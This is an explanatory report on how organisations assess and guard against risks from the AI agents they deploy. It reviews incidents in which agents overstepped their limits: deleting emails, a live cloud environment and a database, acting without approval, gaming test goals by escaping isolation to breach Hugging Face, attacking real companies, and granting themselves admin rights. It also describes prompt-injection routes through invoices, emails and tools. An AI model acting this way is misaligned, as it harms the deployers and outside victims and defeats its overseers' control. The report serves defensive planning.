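# AI Agent Safety Inside an Organisation: Assessing Risk, Layering Guardrails and Reusing Them Across Domains

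## AI agents, guardrails and who is responsible for them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. Organisations use agents to write and test code, answer customers, sort support tickets and process invoices. An agent changes records, sends emails or moves money itself, often without anyone approving the step first, whereas a chatbot produces text that a person then acts on or ignores.

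The organisation that puts an agent to work is its deployer. Usually, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained the model inside the agent, and the deployer cannot retrain it. The deployer therefore has to improve safety through measures around the model, commonly called guardrails. These cover what the agent can access, which actions need a second check, who monitors the agent, and how to undo any damage it causes.

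### What an agent consists of

The model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or pay a bill on its own. Separate software, called the harness, connects the model to its instructions, tools and data, and to an execution environment, which is the laptop, server or container where commands run. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent in much the same way in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

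Tools are the operations the harness can perform for the model, such as searching a database, sending an email or running a shell command. Memory holds information from earlier steps or earlier sessions. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept the agent's requests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also lists protocols, the standard formats in which agents exchange data with tools and one another. Since version 1.5, it has also counted controls and logging among an agent's core components.

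Suppose an agent pays approved supplier invoices, and an invoice arrives by email. The harness combines the deployer's standing instructions, the task, a description of each tool and the invoice into one text, which it sends to the model. The model replies with a request to look up the purchase order. The harness runs the lookup using a credential for the purchasing system, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The model finds that the order and invoice match and requests a payment to the supplier for the amount due. The harness forwards this request to the payment system, which pays the supplier, and adds the confirmation to the text for the next round. The loop continues until the model reports that the job is done or something stops it.

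The model receives the deployer's instructions and the supplier's invoice as parts of the same text, so it may obey a sentence in the invoice that someone has phrased as an order, which is called prompt injection. A request from the model is only text until the harness or the system behind the tool acts on it, and guardrails that block an action operate before that happens. The harness does not automatically supply these guardrails. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers, states that a harness provides no isolation by itself; isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

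### A renewal that nobody authorised

OpenAI sells agents and so has an interest in promoting them, but its guide has a good example of what is new about them. It gives the same invoice workflow to an employee, a conventional program and an agent. The employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the vendor record and decides whether anything looks odd. The program applies fixed validation rules. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence and chooses which tools to use. On a routine, approved invoice, all three reach the same result.

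If a document-signing subscription needed for invoice processing is about to lapse, the employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The program stops because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task, and try to pay.

That payment can pass every technical check, with an approved vendor, an amount below the limit and a valid credential. But renewing means signing a contract, and nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to one. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its assigned task and add an approval step independent of the agent, so that routine invoices go through and new commitments wait for a person's approval.

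The example is hypothetical, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often agents do this. It also makes the employee look too reliable, since people often renew things they shouldn't. The contrast with the program is more convincing. The program stops when a case fits no rule because it can do nothing else, whereas a deployer buys an agent so that work continues in such cases. The ability that makes the agent useful on an odd invoice also produces the unwanted renewal, and it's hard to see how a deployer could prevent such renewals without losing that usefulness.

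### Mistakes, manipulation and unwanted means

Harm from an agent has three sources. The agent can make a mistake, such as misreading a digit, picking the wrong tool, or giving the right tool the wrong input. Someone can manipulate it. Or it can pursue its task by means that its deployer would reject.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries released in May 2026, gives examples of the last two. In its example of manipulation, a phishing email contains instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In its example of unwanted means, an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. This is called specification gaming, where an agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. The subscription renewal is the same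 kind of case, because the agent had its facts right, nobody deceived it, and the renewal did keep the invoices moving.

The boundaries are not sharp. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs. The insider manipulated the agent without any technical trick. A plain request was enough because the agent's permissions were too wide.

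Sorting harms by source is still useful, because many guardrails work against only one source. A filter for planted instructions will not catch a misread digit, and checking amounts carefully would not have stopped the renewal. A daily cap on the agent's spending, by contrast, limits the loss from all three sources, even if the deployer doesn't know which one it is facing.

### Why the guidance is strongest on manipulation

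Most published advice for deployers comes from computer security professionals, and none of the main documents is binding. The six agencies offer theirs as general material, not legal advice. In December 2025, the open software security community OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a peer-reviewed list of risks to which more than 100 experts contributed. Singapore's framework covers more than security. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, calling it a "living document" in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA issued version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The law firm CMS classes it as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

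NIST's work on agents is still in progress. It began with the January 2026 request for information, and in February NIST added a standards initiative. The initiative will coordinate voluntary guidelines, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. A concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST staff and a co-author from MITRE published ten design tenets based on those responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that a full practice guide is still to come. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents to the January request widely agreed that established cyber security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

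Security analysts start from an adversary, asking who might attack, by what route, and what they could reach. Those questions fit prompt injection well but the other two sources less well. NIST's request covers uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives, but only where their behaviour threatens the confidentiality, availability or integrity of a system. An agent that renews a subscription too readily would hardly count. IMDA, which writes for a broader audience, starts its list of harmful outcomes with plain errors, such as an appointment on the wrong date, followed by unauthorised actions.

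The six agencies discuss specification gaming and invented facts. To detect specification gaming, they specifically recommend reward modelling and adversarial testing, but reward modelling is part of training, in which most deployers are not involved. They give deployers more general advice, such as to write explicit "do-not-do" rules and to compare an agent's current objectives with the approved ones.

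In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents, without instruction, undermine the controls that their operators set, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The intended readers are frontier developers who train and evaluate models. An executive of the security firm Mitiga criticises this focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He notes that the practices "may also apply to deployers" but exclude actions that result from prompt injection. He has security services to sell, but the gap he describes is real, because deployers still have to work out their own approach to ordinary mistakes and overeager agents.

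### Enforced and advisory guardrails

A guardrail is any measure outside the model's training that limits, checks, stops or reverses what an agent does. IMDA uses the word more narrowly, for mechanisms that monitor and constrain behaviour, and lists access controls and human approvals separately. This difference can mislead readers when, for example, Biometric Update quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient". That view makes sense only under a narrow definition, because the access limits and human involvement that NIST also wants are guardrails under the broad one.

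A more useful distinction is between enforced and advisory guardrails. An enforced guardrail blocks an action whatever the model decides. For example, a bank's own system can refuse any payment above a set limit, regardless of how much the agent requests. An advisory guardrail only influences the model's decision or flags an action, as when the agent's instructions tell it not to enter into contracts. The model will probably comply, but the instruction can't block a contract if it doesn't.

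A guardrail is enforced if the forbidden action would fail even when the model decides to take it, and advisory if the action would go through. Human approval is enforced when the payment system holds a transfer until a manager releases it, but advisory when the prompt merely tells the agent to ask a manager first. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends building approvals into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" the ones in its prompt.

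OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. IMDA likewise prefers fixed rules at system level, especially for higher-risk actions, and adds that safeguards in prompts tend to vary from one user to the next. It makes an exception for risks that fixed rules cannot capture, such as harmful content, where a model that judges each case may work best.

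Enforced guardrails also have a weakness, because they cover only the cases someone anticipated. The bank's limit would let the subscription renewal through, since the vendor and amount are both allowed and nobody wrote a rule about contracts. The deployer could add a rule that holds any payment without a matching purchase order, but someone has to think of it beforehand. An instruction to escalate anything that creates a new commitment is weaker, but it covers renewals, leases and licences that nobody listed. A sensible deployer therefore uses both, and reserves enforced guardrails for preventing outcomes it could not accept.

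### Who is responsible for what

The guardrails a deployer can install depend on who runs the agent. OpenAI describes two basic arrangements. In one, the deployer runs the agent on infrastructure it controls and buys only the model's output from a provider. In the other, the provider operates the whole platform, including the harness.

| | Deployer runs the agent | Provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
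| Running the model and processing the data sent to it | Provider | Provider |
| Harness, infrastructure and separation from other customers | Deployer | Mostly provider |
| Protecting credentials | Deployer | Provider, where its platform stores them |
| Who may use the agent, which data and applications it reaches, what authority it has, when it needs approval | Deployer | Deployer |
| The outcome | Deployer | Deployer |

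In a mixed arrangement, a provider may host the harness while a connector inside the deployer's network carries out the agent's requests. The deployer remains responsible for that connector, even though the agent is remote.

The bottom rows of the table suit OpenAI, which sells agents, but IMDA agrees with them and has no such interest. Its framework holds deployers accountable for what their agents do, however many model developers, platform providers and tool makers are involved. OpenAI's commercial position is more evident in its invoice agent, which it assumes can pay routine bills without a person approving each one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and a deployer that followed this advice strictly would probably not let an agent pay invoices at all.

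A deployer that is accountable for an agent someone else runs may be unable to see how it works or what it stores. IMDA says the contract should settle security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection. The deployer should also ask for technical features such as narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the provider can't supply them, IMDA suggests looking for an alternative, building in-house, or giving the agent less to do, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data. Who pays when an agent causes a loss depends on the contract and on local law.

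The deployer also has to make particular people responsible. The six agencies describe a wrong payment caused by a chain of small decisions by separate planning, retrieval and execution agents, with logs so scattered that nobody can tell which part failed. Naming people in advance establishes who has to act, though it does not fix the logs. IMDA reports that PwC Singapore did this for a group of agents that draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case is responsible for whether it is appropriate and whether human oversight is in place, a technology risk team advises on controls, an in-house AI group builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists review and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

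## What has gone wrong when organisations ran their own agents

OpenAI invented the subscription renewal example to illustrate a risk. Several real cases became public between December 2025 and October 2026, and six are documented well enough to suggest which guardrail was missing. Four happened in ordinary use, one of them on a private computer. The other two happened in laboratory tests, where the developers had switched off some of the safeguards their customers get.

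### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data that they had no permission to view. Futurism, drawing on The Information and The Verge, reports that Meta rated this a "SEV1", the second-highest level on its scale for security incidents. Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

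Meta's spokesperson blamed human error, saying that the agent had only answered a question, that a footer identified it as a bot, and that an engineer who knew better or ran other checks would have avoided the problem. A person changed the access, but the agent also acted when it published its answer without anyone's approval. If the agent had only been able to send a draft to the engineer who asked, that engineer could have read it before anyone relied on it.

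The footer was an advisory guardrail, and it failed as these usually do, because the employee saw it and went ahead. Requiring a second person to approve changes that open up sensitive data would have worked against bad advice from any source. According to *Meta Confirms 'Sev 1' Incident*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, Meta's internal report apparently listed other contributing causes, so the agent may be only part of the explanation. Still, a deployer that limits its agent to giving advice should remember that the people who take the advice have permissions the agent lacks.

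### An instruction lost in a full inbox

In February 2026, a personal agent run by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, deleted her emails. She was running OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform, on a Mac mini and had connected it to her personal email. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This approach had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

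Her real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a task grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue believes her instruction to wait was lost in this process. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced her posts on his blog, describes a screenshot in which she tells the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it carries on. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

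Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it "attempted to delete" them. The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but she says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she may have missed something. Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting emails, but it doesn't explain well why the agent ignored later messages.

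The agent needed permission to read emails but not to delete them, because its task was only to make suggestions. With read-only access, it could not have deleted Yue's emails even after losing the instruction. She also could not stop the agent from her phone unless it obeyed her. The weeks of successful testing were misleading too, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

### Amazon's coding agent and a role with too much access

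Amazon sells its coding agent, Kiro, and also uses it internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous company sources, that Kiro and another Amazon tool had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. TechTarget quotes one source as saying that Kiro, working on a live system, had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The December outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

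Amazon disputes much of this. In its statement, it attributes the December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon calls the report of a second AWS event "entirely false". Its statement does not mention what the engineers had asked Kiro to do.

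The two accounts of the December outage are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. Someone gave a role too much access, and an agent using that role may then have chosen a drastic solution. Amazon is right that the outage could not have happened without that access. Its claim that any tool could have caused the same outage is weaker, because a conventional tool deletes an environment only on a command from a person or a script, and most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live one. Amazon also has a commercial interest in defending the tool, and its managers had set a goal that 80 per cent of developers use it every week.

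Amazon now requires peer review before anyone gets access to production, the systems customers rely on. That remedy makes sense under either account. Futurism adds that Amazon's leaders acknowledged at a March meeting that AI-assisted changes were disrupting the retail business too, and promised more oversight of them.

### A deleted television season and the backups that failed

The best-documented cases come from technology companies, whose staff and systems are unusual. A case from October 2026 involves a more ordinary company, though the evidence is thinner. The Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had recently given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the files. The agent's intended task is unknown.

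TV4, the broadcaster, blames human factors and a failed backup system. Its programme director did not rule out AI entirely, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, but in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* she denies that an agent acted independently. The raw footage survived, so the editors can re-edit the season, but it won't air until 2027.

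A working backup would have cut the delay from months to an afternoon, whoever deleted the files. Soon after, William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and it accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them from Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also describes a worse case from April, in which a coding agent running on Claude met an obstacle and deleted the entire database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, which shows that backups protect against an agent only if the agent cannot delete them.

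### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the fullest account. The test measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters, standing instructions and reviewing model that it uses in its products, to find out what the models could do without them. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it.

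The agents worked in isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Many workloads shared this service and a single credential for it. Agents left one another messages through the service, and from 8 July they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They used credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take control of parts of its infrastructure between 11 and 13 July, and copied four private code repositories.

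This is specification gaming, which OpenAI calls reward hacking when a model does it to earn a score. Difficulty made it worse, because an agent that could not succeed by the intended route kept looking for another. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet they accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

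OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June responders traced a monitoring alert to this same test, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. The responders took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents got onto the internet through a different flaw.

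So the monitoring worked, at least in part, but OpenAI had no rule that an alert of this kind stops the run until someone can explain it. The people in charge of incident response did not know about the messages between agents or understand their importance, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the break-in when it disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July.

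### Claude models on an internet that was supposed to be closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. Each time, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected. Here too, the models ran without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products.

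The models did not all react in the same way when they reached real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database of several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used.
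- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by a configuration change and tried to give up, but a flaw in the test prevented it from quitting, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. It went on to enter a third party's system and read one person's private information.

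Anthropic changed its mind about what caused the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since Claude had been told something false and had arguably acted on it reasonably. By September Anthropic thought this view was too generous. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence, and found that making the environment look more real hardly changed what the model did, and that only unambiguous proof that it was real made the model stop. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

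The operational failure is the part a deployer could have fixed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had verified that the environment was closed, the prompt did not list which systems were in scope, and no monitor could intervene during a run. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording gave the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. The new wording is still advisory, but it remains valid if the network turns out to be open.

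### What the tests can tell an ordinary deployer

There are good reasons to doubt that these incidents predict how an invoice agent would behave. The models had instructions to attack something. Some had far more room for reasoning than OpenAI's products allow, and the developers ran the tests many thousands of times. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In later experiments, OpenAI found that restoring the harness and instructions from its products could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

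Those experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI ran them on its own products with a particular harness. A deployer that buys only the model's output and builds the rest itself does not automatically get OpenAI's instructions or reviewing model, so it can't assume the same reduction.

Two other incidents in OpenAI's report involved tasks unrelated to hacking, which makes it harder to argue that only hacking tests produce this behaviour. In May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents it could not open. After a long search for a way round the problem, it tried to break into the package service to get internet access. Another agent had to publish a social media post with a particular timestamp, which the interface gave it no way to set. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. These agents were also in a research setting,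 without the product safeguards, but the same conditions can easily arise by accident in a deployment, for instance when a link breaks or a permission expires.

I don't think a deployer should rely on the model's good sense when an agent cannot finish its task. The agent needs a permitted way to report this, and the deployer should test what it does when given an impossible task, which few demonstrations include. Two disclosures in nine days show that such behaviour is possible, although the law firm Lowenstein Sandler is right that they do not establish an industry pattern. A deployer can check for the behaviour without knowing how common it is.

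### Why nobody knows how often this happens

The rate of incidents can't be calculated because there is no count of incidents or of the opportunities for them. Nobody publishes how many agents organisations run or how many actions those agents take. Incidents become public mostly when a company chooses to disclose them or an employee talks to a journalist.

Many organisations would not know they had anything to disclose. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. On 15 October India's computer emergency response agency, CERT-In, announced that AI developers had voluntarily reported agents entering live systems at Indian organisations. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that none of those organisations had detected the access.

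Public databases inherit these gaps. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Meta case rests on one article in The Verge. The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) is labelled "AI generated". Such entries are useful for finding cases but add little evidence, and several may trace back to the same reporter.

Most counts of such incidents come from companies with a product to sell. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera is a data security firm whose products include Agent Guardian. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study, Cyera went through 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found actual damage in 137 cases, and in 65 of these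 the damage came from deleted data. The agent nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask before running a dangerous command.

The study shows how coding agents fail, but it can't show how often they fail or whether they fail more than other agents. Programmers tend to post about a deleted database, while an accounts department that pays the wrong supplier probably keeps quiet. Cyera also estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. This is plausible for deletions, but it assumes that the person pays attention.

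Anthropic's July figures come closest to a real rate, with six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But even this rate is unreliable, because the search missed a batch of records, where the fourth case later turned up, and all the runs were security tests without the usual safeguards. Applying it to a customer service agent would be a mistake, since the true rate there could be higher or lower.

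### The cases compared

Even without a rate, the cases can help a deployer look for gaps in its own guardrails. None of them involved an outside attacker, although most published guidance concentrates on attackers. This is partly because Cyera excluded attacks and the press often reports them as ordinary hacking. OpenAI's case comes close to manipulation, because messages from other agents helped to draw agents away from their task.

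People often disagree about what caused the harm, and the company involved usually prefers the explanation that blames a person. It is easier to agree on which guardrail was missing. In Yue's case and the Claude tests, the agents had only prompt instructions where they needed an enforced limit. OpenAI did enforce a limit on network access, but its agents broke through it, so even an enforced guardrail needs a backup.

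| Case | Source of harm | Guardrail missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum agent, March 2026 | Mistake, which the agent published without approval | No enforced approval before posting; apparently no second check on the access change |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 (personal use) | Probably a mistake, after compaction removed an instruction | Permission to delete when reading was enough; no independent way to stop the agent remotely |
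| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Disputed: unwanted means, or a person's configuration error | Role with too much access; no compulsory peer review |
| Mastiff's television season, October 2026 | Disputed: an agent's deletion, or human factors | Backup failed |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 (test) | Unwanted means, reinforced by messages between agents | Isolation depended on a shared service with flaws; alerts did not stop the run; product safeguards off |
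| Claude models, disclosed July and September 2026 (tests) | Unwanted means, after a false statement about the environment | Internet left open; scope not stated; no live monitoring able to intervene; product safeguards off |

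## Identifying and ranking the risks of a particular agent

In hindsight, the missing guardrail was fairly obvious in most of these cases. A deployer has to find such gaps before its agent starts work, without reliable figures on how often agents fail. It can still establish what a particular agent can do and how much of that the enforced guardrails would stop. The deployer first lists its agents and asks whether each task needs one. It then records what each agent can reach, traces how outside text could lead it to do harm, estimates the worst damage, ranks the risks and decides which later changes call for a new review.

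### An inventory with owners

OpenAI recommends an inventory of all agents, including pilots, that records each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. For an agent that pays invoices, the owner might be the head of accounts payable, who knows what a normal day's payments look like. The IT team that hosts the agent would be a poor choice because it can't judge whether a payment was proper.

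A register of agents is hard to keep complete. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. It recommends that one system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that organisations should regularly compare the register with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent that isn't on it. Denying access makes the register an enforced guardrail. An unregistered agent fails when it first tries to reach a company system, which gives its creator a reason to register it. The rule won't catch an agent that uses an employee's own login, because its activity looks like the employee's.

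Organisations also acquire agents as features of purchased software. According to IMDA, MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, confines these features to the product they came with by default, since a vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly within its own product but not on actions that cross into other companies' systems. The inventory entry for such a feature can be short, as long as someone has checked that the confinement works.

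### Whether the task needs an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process. IMDA says that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better. Neither offers a test for when to do without an agent. A simple one is whether the staff who do the job can write down rules for nearly every case, because a conventional program is then enough.

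It is often sensible to split a task between a conventional program and an agent. Suppose a company receives 400 invoices a day, and a program can match 350 of them to a purchase order and a delivery record. The agent handles only the other 50, and it can prepare them for a person instead of paying them. Bank of Singapore limits its agents in a similar way when checking the sources of clients' wealth. According to IMDA, the agents extract figures from tax and company documents and draft a memo, but they start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people make the decisions.

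Splitting the task leaves the agent with the odd cases, where it is most likely to be wrong, and somebody has to read 50 files a day. Many deployers will decide that this defeats the purpose of using an agent and let it pay all 400 invoices itself, which makes the remaining steps more important.

### What the agent can reach

The deployer next records the agent's reachable surface, which is all the data, systems, actions and destinations it can get to. This record should be based on the permissions the agent actually holds, because a project description shows only what somebody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of the difference: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

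A list of tools is not detailed enough. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, point out that a single tool can allow many different actions. One connector to the code-hosting service GitHub, for example, lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. IMDA suggests separating reading from writing, and separating sandboxes, internal systems and external systems. If an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, the deployer has to record everything the logged-in account can do, since the agent can do whatever a person could do at that computer.

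For the invoice agent, the record might contain these entries:

- **Data:** incoming invoices, purchase orders, supplier records with bank details, and supplier contracts.
- **Systems:** the mailbox for invoices, the purchasing system and the payment system.
- **Actions:** look up an order, pay an invoice, email a supplier, and edit a supplier record. Nobody intended the agent to edit records, but the permission came with the purchasing system's standard role.
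- **Destinations:** any bank account the payment system accepts, any email address, any colleague the agent can message, and the model provider, which processes whatever the agent reads.

### From an incoming email to a payment

With the record, the deployer can trace each path from text it doesn't control to a consequential action. For each path, OpenAI recommends finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. IMDA calls mapping these paths "taint tracing" because it follows untrusted data through every workflow the data could affect.

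The shortest path for the invoice agent runs from a forged invoice to a payment, and the boundary is whatever limit the payment system enforces. A slower path goes through the supplier record. A fraudster emails to say that a supplier has changed banks, the agent updates the record, and it then pays the supplier's next genuine invoice into the fraudster's account. A rule that payments must match the supplier record would not prevent this, because the record is now wrong. A third path involves no payment. Someone requests a copy of a contract, supposedly to settle a discrepancy, and the agent attaches it to its reply.

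Untrusted input can reach an agent through its tools as well as through emails and websites. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. A deployer that traced only incoming email would miss this attack.

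More fundamentally, tracing forwards from untrusted text can miss cases where the agent makes a mistake or pursues its task by unwanted means, since neither requires hostile text. The deployer should therefore also work backwards from each consequential action and ask what could lead the agent to take it wrongly. For example, the agent might misread a decimal point in an invoice, pay a duplicate or forged one, or pay for a renewal because it seemed helpful.

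### Starting from threats, capabilities or the use case

A trace includes only the risks that the people drawing it think of, so a checklist helps. Published checklists have three different starting points, and each brings out different risks.

The most familiar kind is a list of threats. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort threats into five classes:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, or somebody misuses its access.
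- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks a permission at start-up and never again.
- **Behaviour:** the agent games its goal, deceives people or follows a manipulator.
- **Structure:** a failure spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct who or what caused an outcome.

OWASP's ten entries, such as goal hijacking and memory poisoning, are more specific and suit an engineer looking for particular attacks.

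Such lists include risks that a finance manager might not think of, such as a tool whose description misleads the agent into choosing it. Ordinary errors are harder to find in them. For example, the agencies put inaccurate output under accountability, where few readers would look for it. A threat list is also the same for an agent that pays suppliers and one that books meeting rooms, so the deployer still has to work out which threats matter for its own agent.

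Khoo and colleagues, from Singapore's government technology agency GovTech and a Singapore university, start from what the agent can do on its own. Their Agentic Risk & Capability Framework lists capabilities such as planning, running code, managing files, sending official communications and making business transactions. It links each capability to entries in a register of risks, and each risk to controls. The register also covers an agent's components and design, so even a simple agent has to meet a minimum standard.

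This approach works well for the subscription renewal. The framework defines business transactions as exchanges of money, services or commitments, and its register includes transactions that bind the organisation without proper approval. A deployer working through the register would therefore have to consider renewals, even if they hadn't thought of an attacker. If the agent also emails suppliers, the entry on official communications covers the risk that it makes promises the company can't keep.

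The framework's main weakness is that it considers capabilities one at a time. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that risks from combining capabilities may remain after the controls are in place, and an agent that can both read contracts and send email is an obvious example. They also acknowledge that they have not evaluated the framework empirically. In their two hypothetical examples, scoring reduces a research agent's 38 applicable risks to 10, which call for 17 controls, and a coding agent's 48 risks to 25. Scoring therefore saves work, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it keeps the right risks. The research agent's final 10 include a risk from operating a computer screen, which that agent can't do. Anyone who adopts the register should check each entry.

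The third starting point is the use case. The first part of IMDA's framework lists factors that affect how bad a failure would be: how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent sees sensitive data or reaches external systems, how much it can change, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Other factors affect how likely a failure is, including the agent's autonomy, the task's complexity, exposure to outside content and dependence on an outside provider. A manager can assess these factors without security training and quickly see that an agent paying invoices needs more care than one summarising meetings.

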